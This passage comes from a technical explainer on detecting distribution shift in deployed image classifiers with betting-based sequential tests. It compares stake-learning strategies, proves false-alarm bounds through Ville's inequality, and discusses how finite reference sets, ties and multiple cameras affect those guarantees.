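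The early steps are large. On clean data, the first image moves the stake from 0 to the limit of ±1 about 87% of the time. Later swings are smaller but still reduce the capital when nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues therefore place no bet when the proposed stake is small, here below about 0.2 in size, and they found that this made detection more powerful. However, a shift with m below about 0.017 calls for a stake below 0.2, so the monitor will mostly not bet on such a shift.

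Their regret bound is 2 ln(1 + 4t) + 1/2, which is 17 after 1,000 images, but it compares the monitor only with stakes between −1 and 1. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, explain that many monitors use only this half of the legal range because a factor can come close to zero near the full stake, which makes the slope h very large and disrupts the learner. Capping λ at 1 slows growth under big shifts. No factor can then exceed 1.5, so the quickest possible alarm at 100 takes 12 images instead of 7.

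Chen and Wang's own learner uses the full range of allowed stakes. It adds a penalty that becomes infinite at the largest allowed stakes, so the stake can approach them without reaching them. Chen and Wang also give the more common version of the Newton step, which has 2.22 instead of 4 in the formula above and so adjusts the stake less sharply. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) gives the same step size for learning several stakes at once.

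A more direct approach is to estimate the best stake from the past ranks and bet that amount. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe a rule, GRAPA, that searches for the stake with the highest log growth on the data so far, and an approximation that takes less computation. The Newton step takes slightly more computation than the approximation and much less than the full search.

#### Mixing over many stakes

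The monitor can also avoid choosing. It splits its starting capital evenly over all stakes from −2 to 2, lets each portion bet its own stake forever, and adds up the results:

S = (1/4) × ∫ from −2 to 2 of (product of 1 + λ(u − 1/2) over all images so far) dλ.

The portions of capital bet at good stakes grow and soon dominate the total. Because the bets are linear in the stake, the total changes as if a single bettor used the average of all the stakes, weighted by the capital behind each. This is Thomas Cover's universal portfolio from 1991, which other monitors restart over time to catch late shifts.

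Agrawal and Ramdas show that the regret of this mixture, measured against the full range of stakes, is at most ln(1 + t) + 1 on every sequence. They also prove a lower bound. For 1,000 near-uniform ranks, the regret is between 2.0 and 7.9 by these two bounds.

The three guarantees can be compared on an example in which the shift has m = 0.05 from the first image and the best stake earns its average of 0.015 per image. A monitor that used the best stake throughout would reach a capital of 100 after about 310 images.

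| Learner | Stakes it competes with | Regret bound at 1,000 images | Images until the bound ensures an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free gradient descent | −1.8 to 1.8 | about 850 | about 3 million |
| Online Newton step | −1 to 1 | 17.1 | about 1,500 |
| Even mixture | −2 to 2 | 7.9 | about 820 |

These are worst-case figures, and all three learners will usually be quicker. But the mixture has by far the best worst case, and it has no step size to tune.

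The integral over stakes has no simple running update, but a grid of stakes can replace it. With 41 stakes at intervals of 0.1, each image requires 41 multiplications, far less computation than running the classifier. The capital is always at least 1/41 of what the best stake on the grid has earned, so the regret in log capital against that stake never exceeds ln 41, or about 3.7. The best stake overall is usually within 0.05 of a grid point, and a 0.05 error reduces log capital by about 0.0001 per image.

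An even split of the capital wastes money on extreme stakes when the data have not shifted. Agrawal and Ramdas instead place much more of the capital on stakes near zero, while leaving some on every legal stake. On unshifted data, the regret eventually grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm, and the worst-case bound is still logarithmic, but with a larger constant. An earlier mixture of this kind, by Orabona and Jun, left out the most extreme stakes. Under shifts for which one of those stakes is best, its regret grows with every image.

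Anyone who can't decide between two learners can split the starting capital equally between them. The total is then always at least half of what the better learner would have made with all of the capital, so the regret in log capital is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

### Older betting functions

The first monitors of this type used curved bets. With ranks oriented so that high u is suspicious, the power bet is

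b = κ(1 − u)^(κ − 1),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At κ = 1/2 the factor is 0.5 at u = 0, breaks even at u = 0.75 and is 5 at u = 0.99. The bet can lose at most half of the capital on one image, and there is no limit to what it can win. This makes it good at exploiting a few extreme images. It is also dangerous with a fixed reference set, because an image that scores above all n reference images has u = 1, and the factor becomes infinite. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, avoid this by adding 1 to both the count and the total when they compute the rank.

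The simple mixture averages the power bets over all κ from 0 to 1, which removes the need to choose one. Like each power bet, it gains capital only when values cluster near one particular end of the range.

Fedorova and colleagues removed that restriction with the plug-in bet, which estimates the density of all past ranks with a smooth curve and uses that curve as the next betting factor. Smoothing is usually inaccurate near the edges of an interval, so they add mirror images of the ranks beyond 0 and 1 before fitting the curve. They prove that if the ranks settle into a stable distribution and the estimate converges to it, the long-run growth rate is at least as good as that of any fixed bet.

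They compared the two on 9,298 scanned handwritten digits, whose original order is known not to be random. In that order, the simple mixture of power bets ended at 2.0 × 10^10 and the plug-in bet at 3.9 × 10^8. On randomly shuffled digits, both ended near 0.01. The plug-in bet did somewhat worse on the original order, presumably because the digits produced ranks that suit power bets and because learning a whole curve takes data. On a second dataset, of satellite measurements, the power bets were not good enough and the plug-in bet was needed.

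The Simple Jumper of Vovk and colleagues returns to linear bets. It splits the capital equally among three accounts with stakes −1, 0 and 1. Before each image, it takes 1% from every account, divides that money equally among the three, and then bets with each account. This keeps a little money on the losing side, so the monitor can change the direction of its bets if the ranks start to shift the other way. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software still offers the power bet, the simple mixture and the Simple Jumper.

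Here is how the main strategies do on the five images from the start of this section and on their mirrored version. The Newton step is from Shaer and colleagues, without the rule that skips small bets.

| Strategy | Capital, original ranks | Capital, mirrored ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed stake in hindsight (2 or −2) | 6.51 | 6.51 |
| Fixed stake of 1 | 2.96 | 0.19 |
| Power bet with κ = 1/2 | 2.69 | 0.07 |
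| Even mixture over −2 to 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Online Newton step | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Simple Jumper | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Scale-free gradient descent | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Five images are far too few to rank the learners, but they do show the disadvantage of starting without knowing the direction of the shift. The two bets that assume high ranks do well when that assumption is right but lose most of their capital when it is wrong. The assumption would be risky for an entropy monitor, because a classifier that becomes falsely confident lowers the ranks.

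## Why false alarms are bounded at every moment

The strategies above win at very different speeds, but the same false-alarm bound holds for all of them on unshifted images. Under the null hypothesis, the scores are independent draws from one known, continuous distribution F, so the rank values u = F(score) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The proof needs u to average 1/2 given everything seen so far, which uniformity alone does not guarantee. If a camera froze on a randomly chosen picture, each u would be uniform when considered by itself, but the first would determine all the others, and the monitor could bet on them with certainty. Dependent images can break this condition, and so can an estimated reference distribution.

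### The proof

Take image t, and write S_{t−1} for the capital before it arrives. Given the earlier images, S_{t−1} and the stake λ_t are known numbers, and only u_t is still random. Therefore

E[S_t | earlier images] = S_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t × (E[u_t | earlier images] − 1/2)) = S_{t−1}.

The capital S_t is a test martingale because it starts at 1, never goes negative, and has an expected next value, given the earlier images, equal to its current value. Averaging over the earlier images as well gives E[S_t] = 1 for every t. Bar and colleagues prove this for stakes between −1 and 1, but the same argument covers the range their monitor allows, −2 to 2.

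Because the average capital is at most 1, large values must be rare at any single moment. If more than 1% of runs had capital of 100 or more after 1,000 images, the average would exceed 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 is at least 1/α with probability at most α. But the bound at image 1,000 doesn't cover a run that reached 100 at image 400 and fell back to 3 by image 1,000.

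To include such runs, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its capital reaches 1/α. Stopping just means setting the stake to zero, and the monitor decides to do so using past images only. The capital is therefore still a test martingale, and it still averages 1 after any number N of images. Every run that has reached 1/α by then still holds at least that much, and the other runs hold at least nothing, so

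1 ≥ (1/α) × P(the capital has reached 1/α by image N).

The probability on the right is thus at most α. It can only rise as N grows, but it never passes α, however large N gets. This gives Ville's inequality:

P(S_t ≥ 1/α for some t ≥ 1) ≤ α.

If 10,000 monitors run on unshifted data, each starting with $1 and stopping with an alarm when it reaches $100, their combined wealth averages $10,000 at any moment. That is enough for only 100 monitors to have $100 each, so on average at most 1% of them ever raise an alarm.

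According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Jean Ville was the first to formulate test martingales, though he called them martingales. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the proof above for supermartingales, whose conditional expectation may also fall. The only change is that the average capital is at most 1 instead of exactly 1, which is enough for the inequality to hold. A monitor can therefore deduct a penalty from every bet, for instance to allow for errors in the reference distribution, without weakening the bound.

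### Alarm thresholds

With α = 0.05 the monitor raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20, and with α = 0.01 when it reaches 100. A stricter level delays detection fairly little because capital grows exponentially after a shift. To go from 20 to 100, log capital has to rise by ln 5 ≈ 1.6, which takes about 107 more images at the best stake for the mild shift with m = 0.05.

The bound can also be close to the true false-alarm rate. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that the gap depends on how far the capital overshoots the threshold. For example, if a monitor has a fixed stake of 1, a threshold of 100 and a betting factor that never exceeds 1.5, its capital at an alarm is between 100 and 150. On unshifted images, the runs without an alarm eventually lose practically all their capital, so the runs with an alarm account for the whole average of 1. Between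 1/150 and 1/100 of runs therefore raise a false alarm, or 0.67% to 1%. A monitor that keeps its stake near zero loses its capital much more slowly, so it will raise fewer false alarms over any realistic run.

### Checking and stopping at will

Ville's inequality covers the whole path of the capital, so checking more often can't raise the false-alarm probability above α. An engineer who checks once a week can at worst miss a crossing between checks. The engineer can also stop for any reason. Ramdas and Wang state the general result, the optional stopping theorem: under the null hypothesis, the expected capital at the stopping time is at most 1 for any stopping rule that uses only the information available at that time.

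They illustrate the difference from p-values with a data scientist, Bob, who plans to collect 10,000 observations and gets a p-value of 0.04. Bob looked at the data once along the way, after 5,000 observations, and his boss asks what he would have done if the result had been extreme then. Bob says he would have stopped. His p-value is therefore wrong, because its calculation assumed that he would always collect all 10,000. If Bob had reported his capital instead, the question would not have mattered, because he could legitimately stop at either 5,000 or 10,000.

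Stopping early can also save a lot of data. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and we want an error rate of 5% in both directions. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. Ramdas and Wang simulated a sequential test that bets on the 60% coin, rejects fairness when its capital reaches 20, and stops without rejecting when its capital falls to 0.05. It needed about 139 tosses on average, whichever coin was used. We can't expect the same saving from an image monitor, because we don't know in advance what the shift will look like and the monitor never stops without raising an alarm.

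Pausing the test does not weaken the false-alarm guarantee either. If one team stops at a capital of 6, another can take over months later with a new betting strategy and continue from 6, even if it chose to continue because the 6 looked promising.

### A stake chosen too late

The proof fails if the monitor observes u before setting λ, because we can then no longer treat λ as a constant when we take the expectation. If the monitor always bets at full size on the winning side, the factor is 1 + 2|u − 1/2|. On unshifted images this factor is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, which gives the average of 1.5 mentioned earlier.

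A monitor that chooses each bet after seeing the image's rank can never lose capital. Five evenly spread ranks would multiply its capital by 6.35, while a monitor that bets before seeing them would lose about a fifth of its capital. Even with no shift, the first monitor's log capital grows by 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.386 per image on average, so its capital reaches 20 times its starting value after about eight images.

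A milder version of this monitor can arise by accident if two lines of code are in the wrong order. If the program updates the stake with the new u and then uses the updated stake to compute the factor, each image shifts the bet towards the winning side before the program settles it. The expected factor is then slightly above 1, and a short test on clean images may not reveal the problem.

Choosing the best of several strategies after seeing their results is a similar mistake. If a detector tries 41 stakes and raises an alarm whenever the wealth from any one of them reaches 1/α, the probability of a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at most 41α. Splitting the starting capital across the 41 stakes keeps the bound at α.

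### What an alarm means

The level α bounds the probability of an alarm if nothing has changed. People easily misread α as the probability that nothing has changed, given an alarm. That probability also depends on how common shifts are and how often the monitor detects them.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 unrelated classifiers for a year, each with its own monitor at α = 0.01. If 10 of them suffer a shift and the monitors detect 9, the monitors on the other 990 will raise at most 9.9 false alarms on average, so about half of all alarms could be false. If 200 classifiers shift and the monitors detect 180, the other 800 will produce at most 8 false alarms on average, or about 4% of all alarms.

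Ville's inequality does not guarantee that a monitor will detect a shift, since a monitor that never bets also satisfies it. The absence of an alarm is therefore reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the monitor would have detected the shifts that matter.

Capital below the threshold is still informative. If it has peaked at 12, the probability of it ever getting that high without a shift is at most 1/12. Ramdas and Wang caution that the peak can exaggerate the evidence, just as judging a company by the most money it ever had would make it look better.

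### Restarts

After an alarm and a repair, the engineer will usually reset the capital to 1. This starts a new game with its own false-alarm probability of up to α. If a camera has 50 real faults over its life, with a reset after each, there are 51 games. At α = 0.01, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%.

Resetting on a schedule is worse. An engineer might reset the monitor every morning so that old losses don't slow detection. Even if the chance of a false alarm is limited to 1% each day, the chance of at least one over a year can then reach 1 − 0.99^365, or 97%. Daily p-values have the same problem. If the resets continue indefinitely, the monitor can guarantee only a long average run length before a false alarm, which is a weaker guarantee.

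The engineer can fix this by giving the k-th game a level of α/2^k. For α = 0.01, the thresholds are 200, 400, 800 and so on. The levels add up to no more than α, so the probability of a false alarm in any of the games is at most α. Each restart only doubles the threshold, but after 50 restarts the required log capital is about 40, so this works best when restarts are rare.

### A hundred monitors

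Suppose a city has 100 cameras with independent images and gives each its own monitor at α = 0.01. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the expected number of false alarms is at most 1.

Dividing α by the number of monitors gives each camera a level of 0.0001 and a threshold of 10,000. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 1%, even if the cameras are dependent. The required log capital doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, so detection takes about twice as long at a steady growth rate.

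Alternatively, the city can average the 100 capitals and raise one alarm when the average reaches 100. The average starts at 1, never goes negative and is a test martingale if no camera has shifted, so its false-alarm probability is also at most 1%. This method is never slower than dividing α among the cameras, because a single capital of 10,000 is enough to bring the average to 100. It is faster when many cameras shift together. For example, if fog affects all of them, each capital only has to reach about 100. But the alarm doesn't show which camera changed.

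*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) studies rules that identify which streams changed. One of them, e-BH, lowers the threshold when several streams have high capital at once.

| Rule | Condition for an alarm | What stays at or below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors | one capital reaches 100 | each unshifted camera's own chance of a false alarm |
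| Divided α | one capital reaches 10,000 | chance of any false alarm |
| e-BH | r capitals reach 10,000/r | expected share of false alarms among the cameras named |
| Averaged capitals | the average reaches 100 | chance of an alarm when no camera has shifted |

Averaging the capitals is valid because the expectation of an average equals the average of the expectations, however strongly the capitals depend on one another. Ramdas and Wang prove that whenever another symmetric rule that is valid under every kind of dependence gives a combined value above 1, the average is at least as large.

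When the monitors' martingales are averaged, each bet must be fair given all the data the monitors have received so far. Suppose camera B films each car one second after camera A. An unusual image from A then makes an unusual image from B more likely, so B's next bet is fair given B's past images alone, but not given the images from both cameras. If the monitors update one after the other, the average is no longer a martingale. Updating them together, once per car, solves this as long as the cars are independent. Monitors that use different scores of the same image can also update together.

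In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) measured what can go wrong when the decision to stop uses more information than the martingale does. They ran a conformal test martingale, which ranks each value against a growing pool, on independent coin flips with a 30% chance of a 1, and stopped at the first five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the capital at that point averaged 1.39, although the coin never changed. Someone who sees the flips knows more about the next rank than someone who sees only the earlier ranks, so the bets were not fair given the flips. The martingale's own alarm is still valid because it depends only on the ranks. The monitor in this section avoids the problem because each new u is independent of all earlier images, including their raw pixels.

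### Available software

Bar and colleagues have published code for their entropy monitor. The tutorial *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, from the Python library MAPIE, describes a more general tool called OnlineMartingaleTest. The tool raises an alarm when the capital exceeds 1 divided by the chosen test level (20 for a level of 0.05), with a stated guarantee that the false-alarm probability is at most that level.

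This tool tests a different null hypothesis, exchangeability, so the user doesn't have to know the reference distribution. However, the tutorial's test needs the true label of every observation. The tutorial puts unshifted held-out data at the start of the stream because a stream that had already shifted before monitoring began could otherwise look exchangeable.

The example uses synthetic data that shifts after 1,080 of 1,680 observations. The table gives the delay for both available betting methods.

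| Stream | Jumper | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | no alarm | no alarm |
| Subtle shift | 192 observations | 409 observations |
| Abrupt shift | 66 observations | 173 observations |

The tutorial's commentary describes the plug-in method as typically faster on the abrupt shift, but the jumper was faster both times in the tutorial's results. One run per stream is too few to show which method is better or to test the false-alarm guarantee.

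## What a finite reference set does to the guarantee

The proof above assumes that the monitor uses F, the exact distribution of clean scores. In practice, the monitor has to estimate F from n reference scores, and any error in the estimate stays the same until the reference set changes. A betting strategy that adapts to past ranks can exploit this error to increase its wealth even when nothing has shifted.

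### How estimation error turns into capital

If the n reference photographs happen to be slightly easier to classify than clean photographs in general, their entropies will be lower, and new clean images will outrank them too often. If u then averages 0.53 instead of 0.5, a bet on high ranks gains capital on clean images just as it would after a mild shift.

For a continuous F, the mean of u over new clean images is 1 minus the average of F over the n reference scores. Those n values of F are independent and uniform, so the mean displacement m has a standard deviation of 1/√(12n) across reference sets. That is 0.029 for 100 reference images and 0.009 for 1,000. By the 6m² rule, the best stake earns an average of 6/(12n) = 1/(2n) in log capital per clean image. An alarm at α = 0.05 requires a log capital of 3.0, which takes about 6n images at this rate. A larger reference set delays the false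 alarm but doesn't prevent it, because any learner whose regret per image approaches zero will eventually exploit the bias unless it has a rule against small bets.

The problem also appears as dependence between the ranks. The score of any one new clean image is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions among the reference scores. But a high first rank is evidence that the reference scores are low, which makes a high second rank more likely. If a monitor stakes λ on each of the first two images, its expected capital afterwards is exactly 1 + λ²/(12n) instead of 1. For n = 3 and λ = 2, that is about 1.11. The capital is no longer a test martingale, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

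Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, derive the joint distribution of such ranks. Given the reference set, the ranks are independent, but their common distribution is uneven in a way that depends on that set. In the error bounds of Gazin and colleagues, t new images ranked against n reference images have an "effective sample size" of nt/(n + t), which stays below n however large t becomes. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) likewise notes that the randomness from a fixed reference set persists no matter how many new observations there are.

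The false-alarm rate can differ a lot from one reference set to another. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) considers a test that flags unusually high scores and is meant to flag 10% of clean data. With 100 reference points, the share it actually flags exceeds 15% for about one reference set in 18. With 1,600 points, even a share above 12% is very unlikely, but a test meant to flag 1% could quite possibly still flag more than 1.5%.

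Shaer and colleagues measured how a finite reference set affects a betting monitor's false-alarm rate. They drew reference sets of various sizes and unshifted streams from the same normal distribution, and ran a monitor that treated its ranks as independent and uniform. Over 100 repetitions per size, the false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 0.05 even with large reference sets, and it was higher with small ones. They had randomised the ranks to make each one uniform by itself, so the dependence between ranks was enough to break the guarantee.

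The 2024 entropy monitor has this flaw because Bar and colleagues assume access to F in their derivation but estimate it from held-out images in practice, without correcting for the difference. With their 12,500 reference images, the typical displacement is only 0.0026, and the best stake would need about 75,000 clean images to reach a capital of 20. The error would hardly show in their test split of 37,500 images, but a camera that classifies one image a second passes 75,000 within a day.

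An evaluation can also hide the error completely. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a betting monitor with a frozen reference set of 500 scores. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove the monitor's false-alarm bound for repeated use of that set, and calls the level nominal. It reports false-alarm rates of at most 1% for all four classifiers tested, but the unshifted test streams were resampled from the same 500 scores. The estimated distribution is exactly right for such streams, so the test can't show how often the monitor raises false alarms when the estimate is wrong.

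### Letting the pool grow

Conformal test martingales avoid the problem by adding every new image to the reference pool. Image t gets the rank value

u = (number of pool scores below + V × number of pool scores equal) / (n + t),

where the pool consists of the n reference images and all t images so far, including the new one, and V is the same random tie-breaker as before.

If all the images come from the same distribution, these ranks are exactly independent and uniform. Before image t arrives, the pool holds n + t − 1 scores, which leave n + t gaps, including those below the lowest score and above the highest. The new score is equally likely to land in any gap, whatever the order of the earlier scores, so the earlier ranks carry no information about the next one. V then spreads u evenly over that gap's range, which makes u uniform.

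The false-alarm bound is α for any n and any score distribution, and it needs no correction for estimation error. Vovk and colleagues assume only exchangeability, which is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution.

The cost comes after a shift, when shifted images enter the pool. Suppose k of them have joined n + t0 clean ones. The next shifted image still has an average rank of 1/2 + m among the clean images, but among images of its own kind it averages 1/2. Its mean displacement in the whole pool is therefore only about

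m × (n + t0) / (n + t0 + k).

Shaer and colleagues call this test-time contamination. They demonstrate it with 100 reference values, 300 unshifted values and then 2,000 values from a bell curve moved up by one standard deviation. Against the fixed reference set, the shifted values keep an average rank of about 0.76. Against the growing pool, their ranks start near the same level, but the formula gives 0.54 by the end, and the measured ranks drift back towards 0.5.

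Wine data show the same pattern. Vovk and colleagues trained a model to predict the quality of white wines, then ran their monitor on 1,100 more white wines followed by 1,599 red ones. With absolute prediction error as the score, the capital stopped growing around observation 2,000 in one of three runs. By then red wines made up about 45% of the pool, and the paper describes the new distribution as having become "a new normal".

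Dilution keeps the total evidence finite. Applying the 6m² rule to the shrinking displacement and summing over all future images gives a total log capital of about 6m²(n + t0). For the mild shift with m = 0.05, present from the first image, the total is 1.5 with 100 reference images, so a typical run never gets far above a capital of 4.5. With 1,000 reference images, the total is 15, and an alarm is very likely. Shaer and colleagues point out that no general theorem ensures that a growing-pool monitor will ever detect a shift.

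### A fixed reference set with a tax on every bet

The conditional conformal test martingale of Shaer and colleagues ranks every image against the same n scores and deducts a penalty for the possible error:

b = 1 + λ(u − 1/2) − |λ|ε.

Here ε is the half-width of a confidence band around the estimated distribution function. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* compares the penalty to a tax because it applies to every bet, whether the bet wins or loses. The largest allowed stake must fall from 2 to 1/(1/2 + ε) to keep b from going negative.

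The usual band comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It states that the estimate strays from F by more than ε at any point with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

If the band holds, each u is within ε of the true F(score). F(score) has mean 1/2 on clean images, so the mean of u is within ε of 1/2. The penalty is then at least as large as any gain the estimation error can produce, so b averages at most 1. The capital is therefore a supermartingale, and the false-alarm probability for that reference set is at most α. The band holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the reference set.

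The table gives ε for δ = 0.1, the value of δ that Shaer and colleagues used in their synthetic experiments. Estimation error exceeds the displacement in the last column, in either direction, for only 10% of reference sets.

| Reference images n | Half-width ε | Displacement exceeded by 10% of reference sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.047 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
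| 4,000 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

With 100 reference images, a bet on high ranks gains capital only when u is above 0.622, so a rank of 0.6 loses capital even though the bet was in the right direction. After a shift, the remaining signal is |m| − ε, and if this is negative, no fixed stake has a positive growth rate. With 500 reference images, the test therefore cannot reliably detect the mild shift with m = 0.05. With 1,000, the remaining signal is 0.011, and the growth rate, which depends on its square, is about a twentieth of what it would be if F were known.

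In return, the signal doesn't fade, because shifted images never enter the reference set. The thousandth shifted image is as informative as the first. If the signal exceeds the band, the monitor is certain to raise an alarm eventually. Shaer and colleagues recommend this method over the growing pool when there are at least about 500 reference images.

The penalty is larger than a linear bet requires, because the band covers the whole distribution function and the proof requires only that the mean of u be within ε of 1/2. For continuous scores, the last column of the table could therefore serve as the penalty at the same δ. It is about 2.6 times smaller, which would make the shift with m = 0.05 detectable with 500 reference images. The full band is necessary for bets of other shapes, because errors elsewhere in the curve can raise their expected payoff.

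### Betting against the exact odds of the next rank

Kuang and Xia also keep the reference set fixed, but they calculate the dependence between ranks exactly. Their method needs no penalty.

The n reference scores leave n + 1 gaps, which are the possible positions of a new image. Suppose c earlier images have already landed in one of them. Their scores divide it into c + 1 smaller gaps. Across the whole line, the n reference scores and t − 1 earlier images leave n + t small gaps, and, as in the growing pool, the next clean image is equally likely to land in any of these. The probability that it lands in the original gap is therefore

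(1 + c) / (n + t).

This holds for every continuous score distribution, and for tied scores once ties are broken at random. Kuang and Xia prove it differently, treating the gap lengths as unknown and updating their distribution after each rank. The result is the law of Pólya's urn, which Gazin and colleagues had already found for ranks of this kind. The urn starts with n + 1 balls of different colours, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour.

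The bet then compares u with its predicted mean instead of 1/2:

b = 1 + λ(u − predicted mean), where the predicted mean is ((n + 1)/2 + sum of past u) / (n + t),

with λ between −1 and 1. Since the prediction is exact, b averages exactly 1 given the earlier ranks, and the capital is a test martingale. The monitor only has to keep a running sum.

Here is the calculation for n = 3, where u can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Suppose the first four images all score above every member of the reference set, so u = 1 each time, and λ = 1 throughout. The last column shows a monitor that keeps comparing u with 1/2.

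| Image | Odds of the four positions | Predicted mean | Factor | Capital | Capital without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 3/6 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.80 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7, 4/7 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 3.60 | 5.06 |

On clean data, the probability of four top ranks in a row is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 = 1/35. It would be 1/256 if the ranks were independent, so the uncorrected monitor underestimates the probability of this run by a factor of about seven.

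More generally, the monitor can propose any probabilities for the next position and multiply its capital by the proposed probability of the observed position divided by its exact probability. Kuang and Xia bet on the distance of u from the middle to detect shifts that push ranks towards both ends, and also split the capital between that bet and the linear one. The false-alarm bound remains α for any choice of proposed probabilities.

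The factors in the table also show the cost. The prediction adapts to past ranks, so after a run of high ranks another high one earns less. Kuang and Xia prove that the expected payoff of image t, for a shift present from the start, is proportional to

(n + 1) / (n + t).

With 1,000 reference images, the signal halves after about 1,000 shifted images and falls to a tenth of its initial size after about 9,000. If the shift comes later, the factor for the k-th shifted image is (n + t0 + 1)/(n + t0 + k), which is practically the same dilution as in the growing pool. Keeping the reference set fixed doesn't prevent this dilution, because the shifted images still enter through the counts.

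The method does reduce noise. If every shifted image scores above all the reference images, u is 1 each time and the payoff doesn't vary. In a growing pool, the same images would also be ranked against each other, so their ranks would vary randomly.

Fading matters less when the reference set is large. Consider a shift with m = 0.1 from the first image and n = 1,000. The predictive bet's signal starts at 0.1 and falls below the penalised bet's constant signal of 0.061 only after about 630 images. At the growth rate of about 0.06 per image for a known F, capital reaches 20 in about 50 images plus the time needed to learn the stake, so the alarm should come long before the two signals cross.

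### Which false-alarm bound holds

The growing pool and the predictive rank martingale have a marginal guarantee, meaning the false-alarm probability is at most α when averaged over random draws of the reference set. For an individual set, it can exceed α. With α = 0.05, up to 10% of reference sets could have a false-alarm probability of 50% or more, by Markov's inequality.

The penalised test has a conditional guarantee. For at least a share 1 − δ of reference sets, the false-alarm probability given that particular set is at most α. For the rest there is no bound below 1. Averaging over both groups gives an overall bound of

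α(1 − δ) + δ = α + (1 − α)δ.

At the published settings of α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.145, almost three times the advertised level. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* gives the same formula for its penalised monitor. Kuang and Xia add that the original theorem conditions on a history that changes with every image, so its formula isn't well defined as printed. The bound above follows from what the theorem was evidently meant to state.

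Neither kind of guarantee implies the other at the same level. Someone who runs one monitor on one reference set for years will care most about that set, and the conditional guarantee at least holds for most sets. A company with hundreds of classifiers, each with its own reference images, will care more about the average across sets. If it instead uses a single reference set for all its cameras, an unlucky draw affects them all, and false alarms on different cameras will tend to occur together even if the cameras' images are independent.

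The penalised test can also achieve an overall level of 0.05 if δ is smaller. With δ = 0.02, the internal level must be (0.05 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) = 0.031, so the alarm threshold rises from 20 to about 33. With 1,000 reference images, the half-width rises from 0.039 to 0.048. This increase is moderate, but it hides some more of the mild shifts. With δ = 0.1, no threshold makes this bound as low as 0.05.

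### Counterexamples and simulations

An upper bound of 0.145 doesn't show that the false-alarm rate ever exceeds 0.05, so Kuang and Xia looked for cases where the penalised test exceeds its nominal level and found two.

One example uses continuous data with n = 5, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.9. About 0.6% of reference sets are then so uneven that a fixed bet on high ranks keeps making money on clean data indefinitely, despite the penalty, and another 0.6% favour low ranks in the same way. The probability of a false alarm is at least 0.0122, so it can exceed the nominal 0.01. However, nobody would run a monitor with five reference images and a band that may fail nine times in ten. The 0.0122 figure is also well below the overall bound, which is 0.90 at these settings.

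The other problem is ties, and it is more serious in practice. In a simulation with n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the reference scores and the stream were both fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1. Over 5,000 runs of 200 flips each, the penalised test raised a false alarm in every run, while the predictive rank martingale raised one in 3.4% of runs.

This happens because about half of the reference scores are 0, so a new 0 gets u ≈ 0.5 and a new 1 gets u = 1. The average is 0.75, which is 0.25 above 1/2, and a penalty of 0.039 is too small to offset that. Shaer and colleagues claim their guarantee for any null distribution, but their proof requires F(score) to have mean 1/2, which it doesn't when scores tie. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* assumes a continuous distribution. Breaking ties at random, as described earlier, makes the proof valid again.

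In simulations on ordinary continuous data, the penalised test kept its false-alarm rate within the nominal 0.05. Kuang and Xia compared five methods: the penalised test, the growing pool, and three versions of the predictive rank martingale. They simulated unshifted streams of 20,000 values from a normal distribution, with 10,000 repetitions and reference sets of 10 to 5,000 values. None of the methods exceeded 0.05. The predictive versions came closest to it, which suggests that they leave less of the allowed error unused.

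This is expected from the width of the band. At δ = 0.1, ε is more than four standard deviations of the false displacement, so a linear bet will hardly ever meet a reference set that produces a displacement that large. For a monitor with continuous scores, the gap between 0.05 and 0.145 reflects a loose proven bound more than extra false alarms.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* reports false-alarm rates below the 0.05 level for every method on ImageNet-C except the growing pool with 4,000 reference images, where the rate was 0.10 even though the growing pool has the exact guarantee. The experiment used only ten random seeds, so a chance false alarm on one clean stream could account for this result.

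### Why no monitor can protect every reference set

Kuang and Xia prove that a stronger guarantee, a false-alarm probability of at most α for every reference set and every clean distribution, is useless. Any monitor that meets it raises an alarm with probability at most α on every stream, shifted or not.

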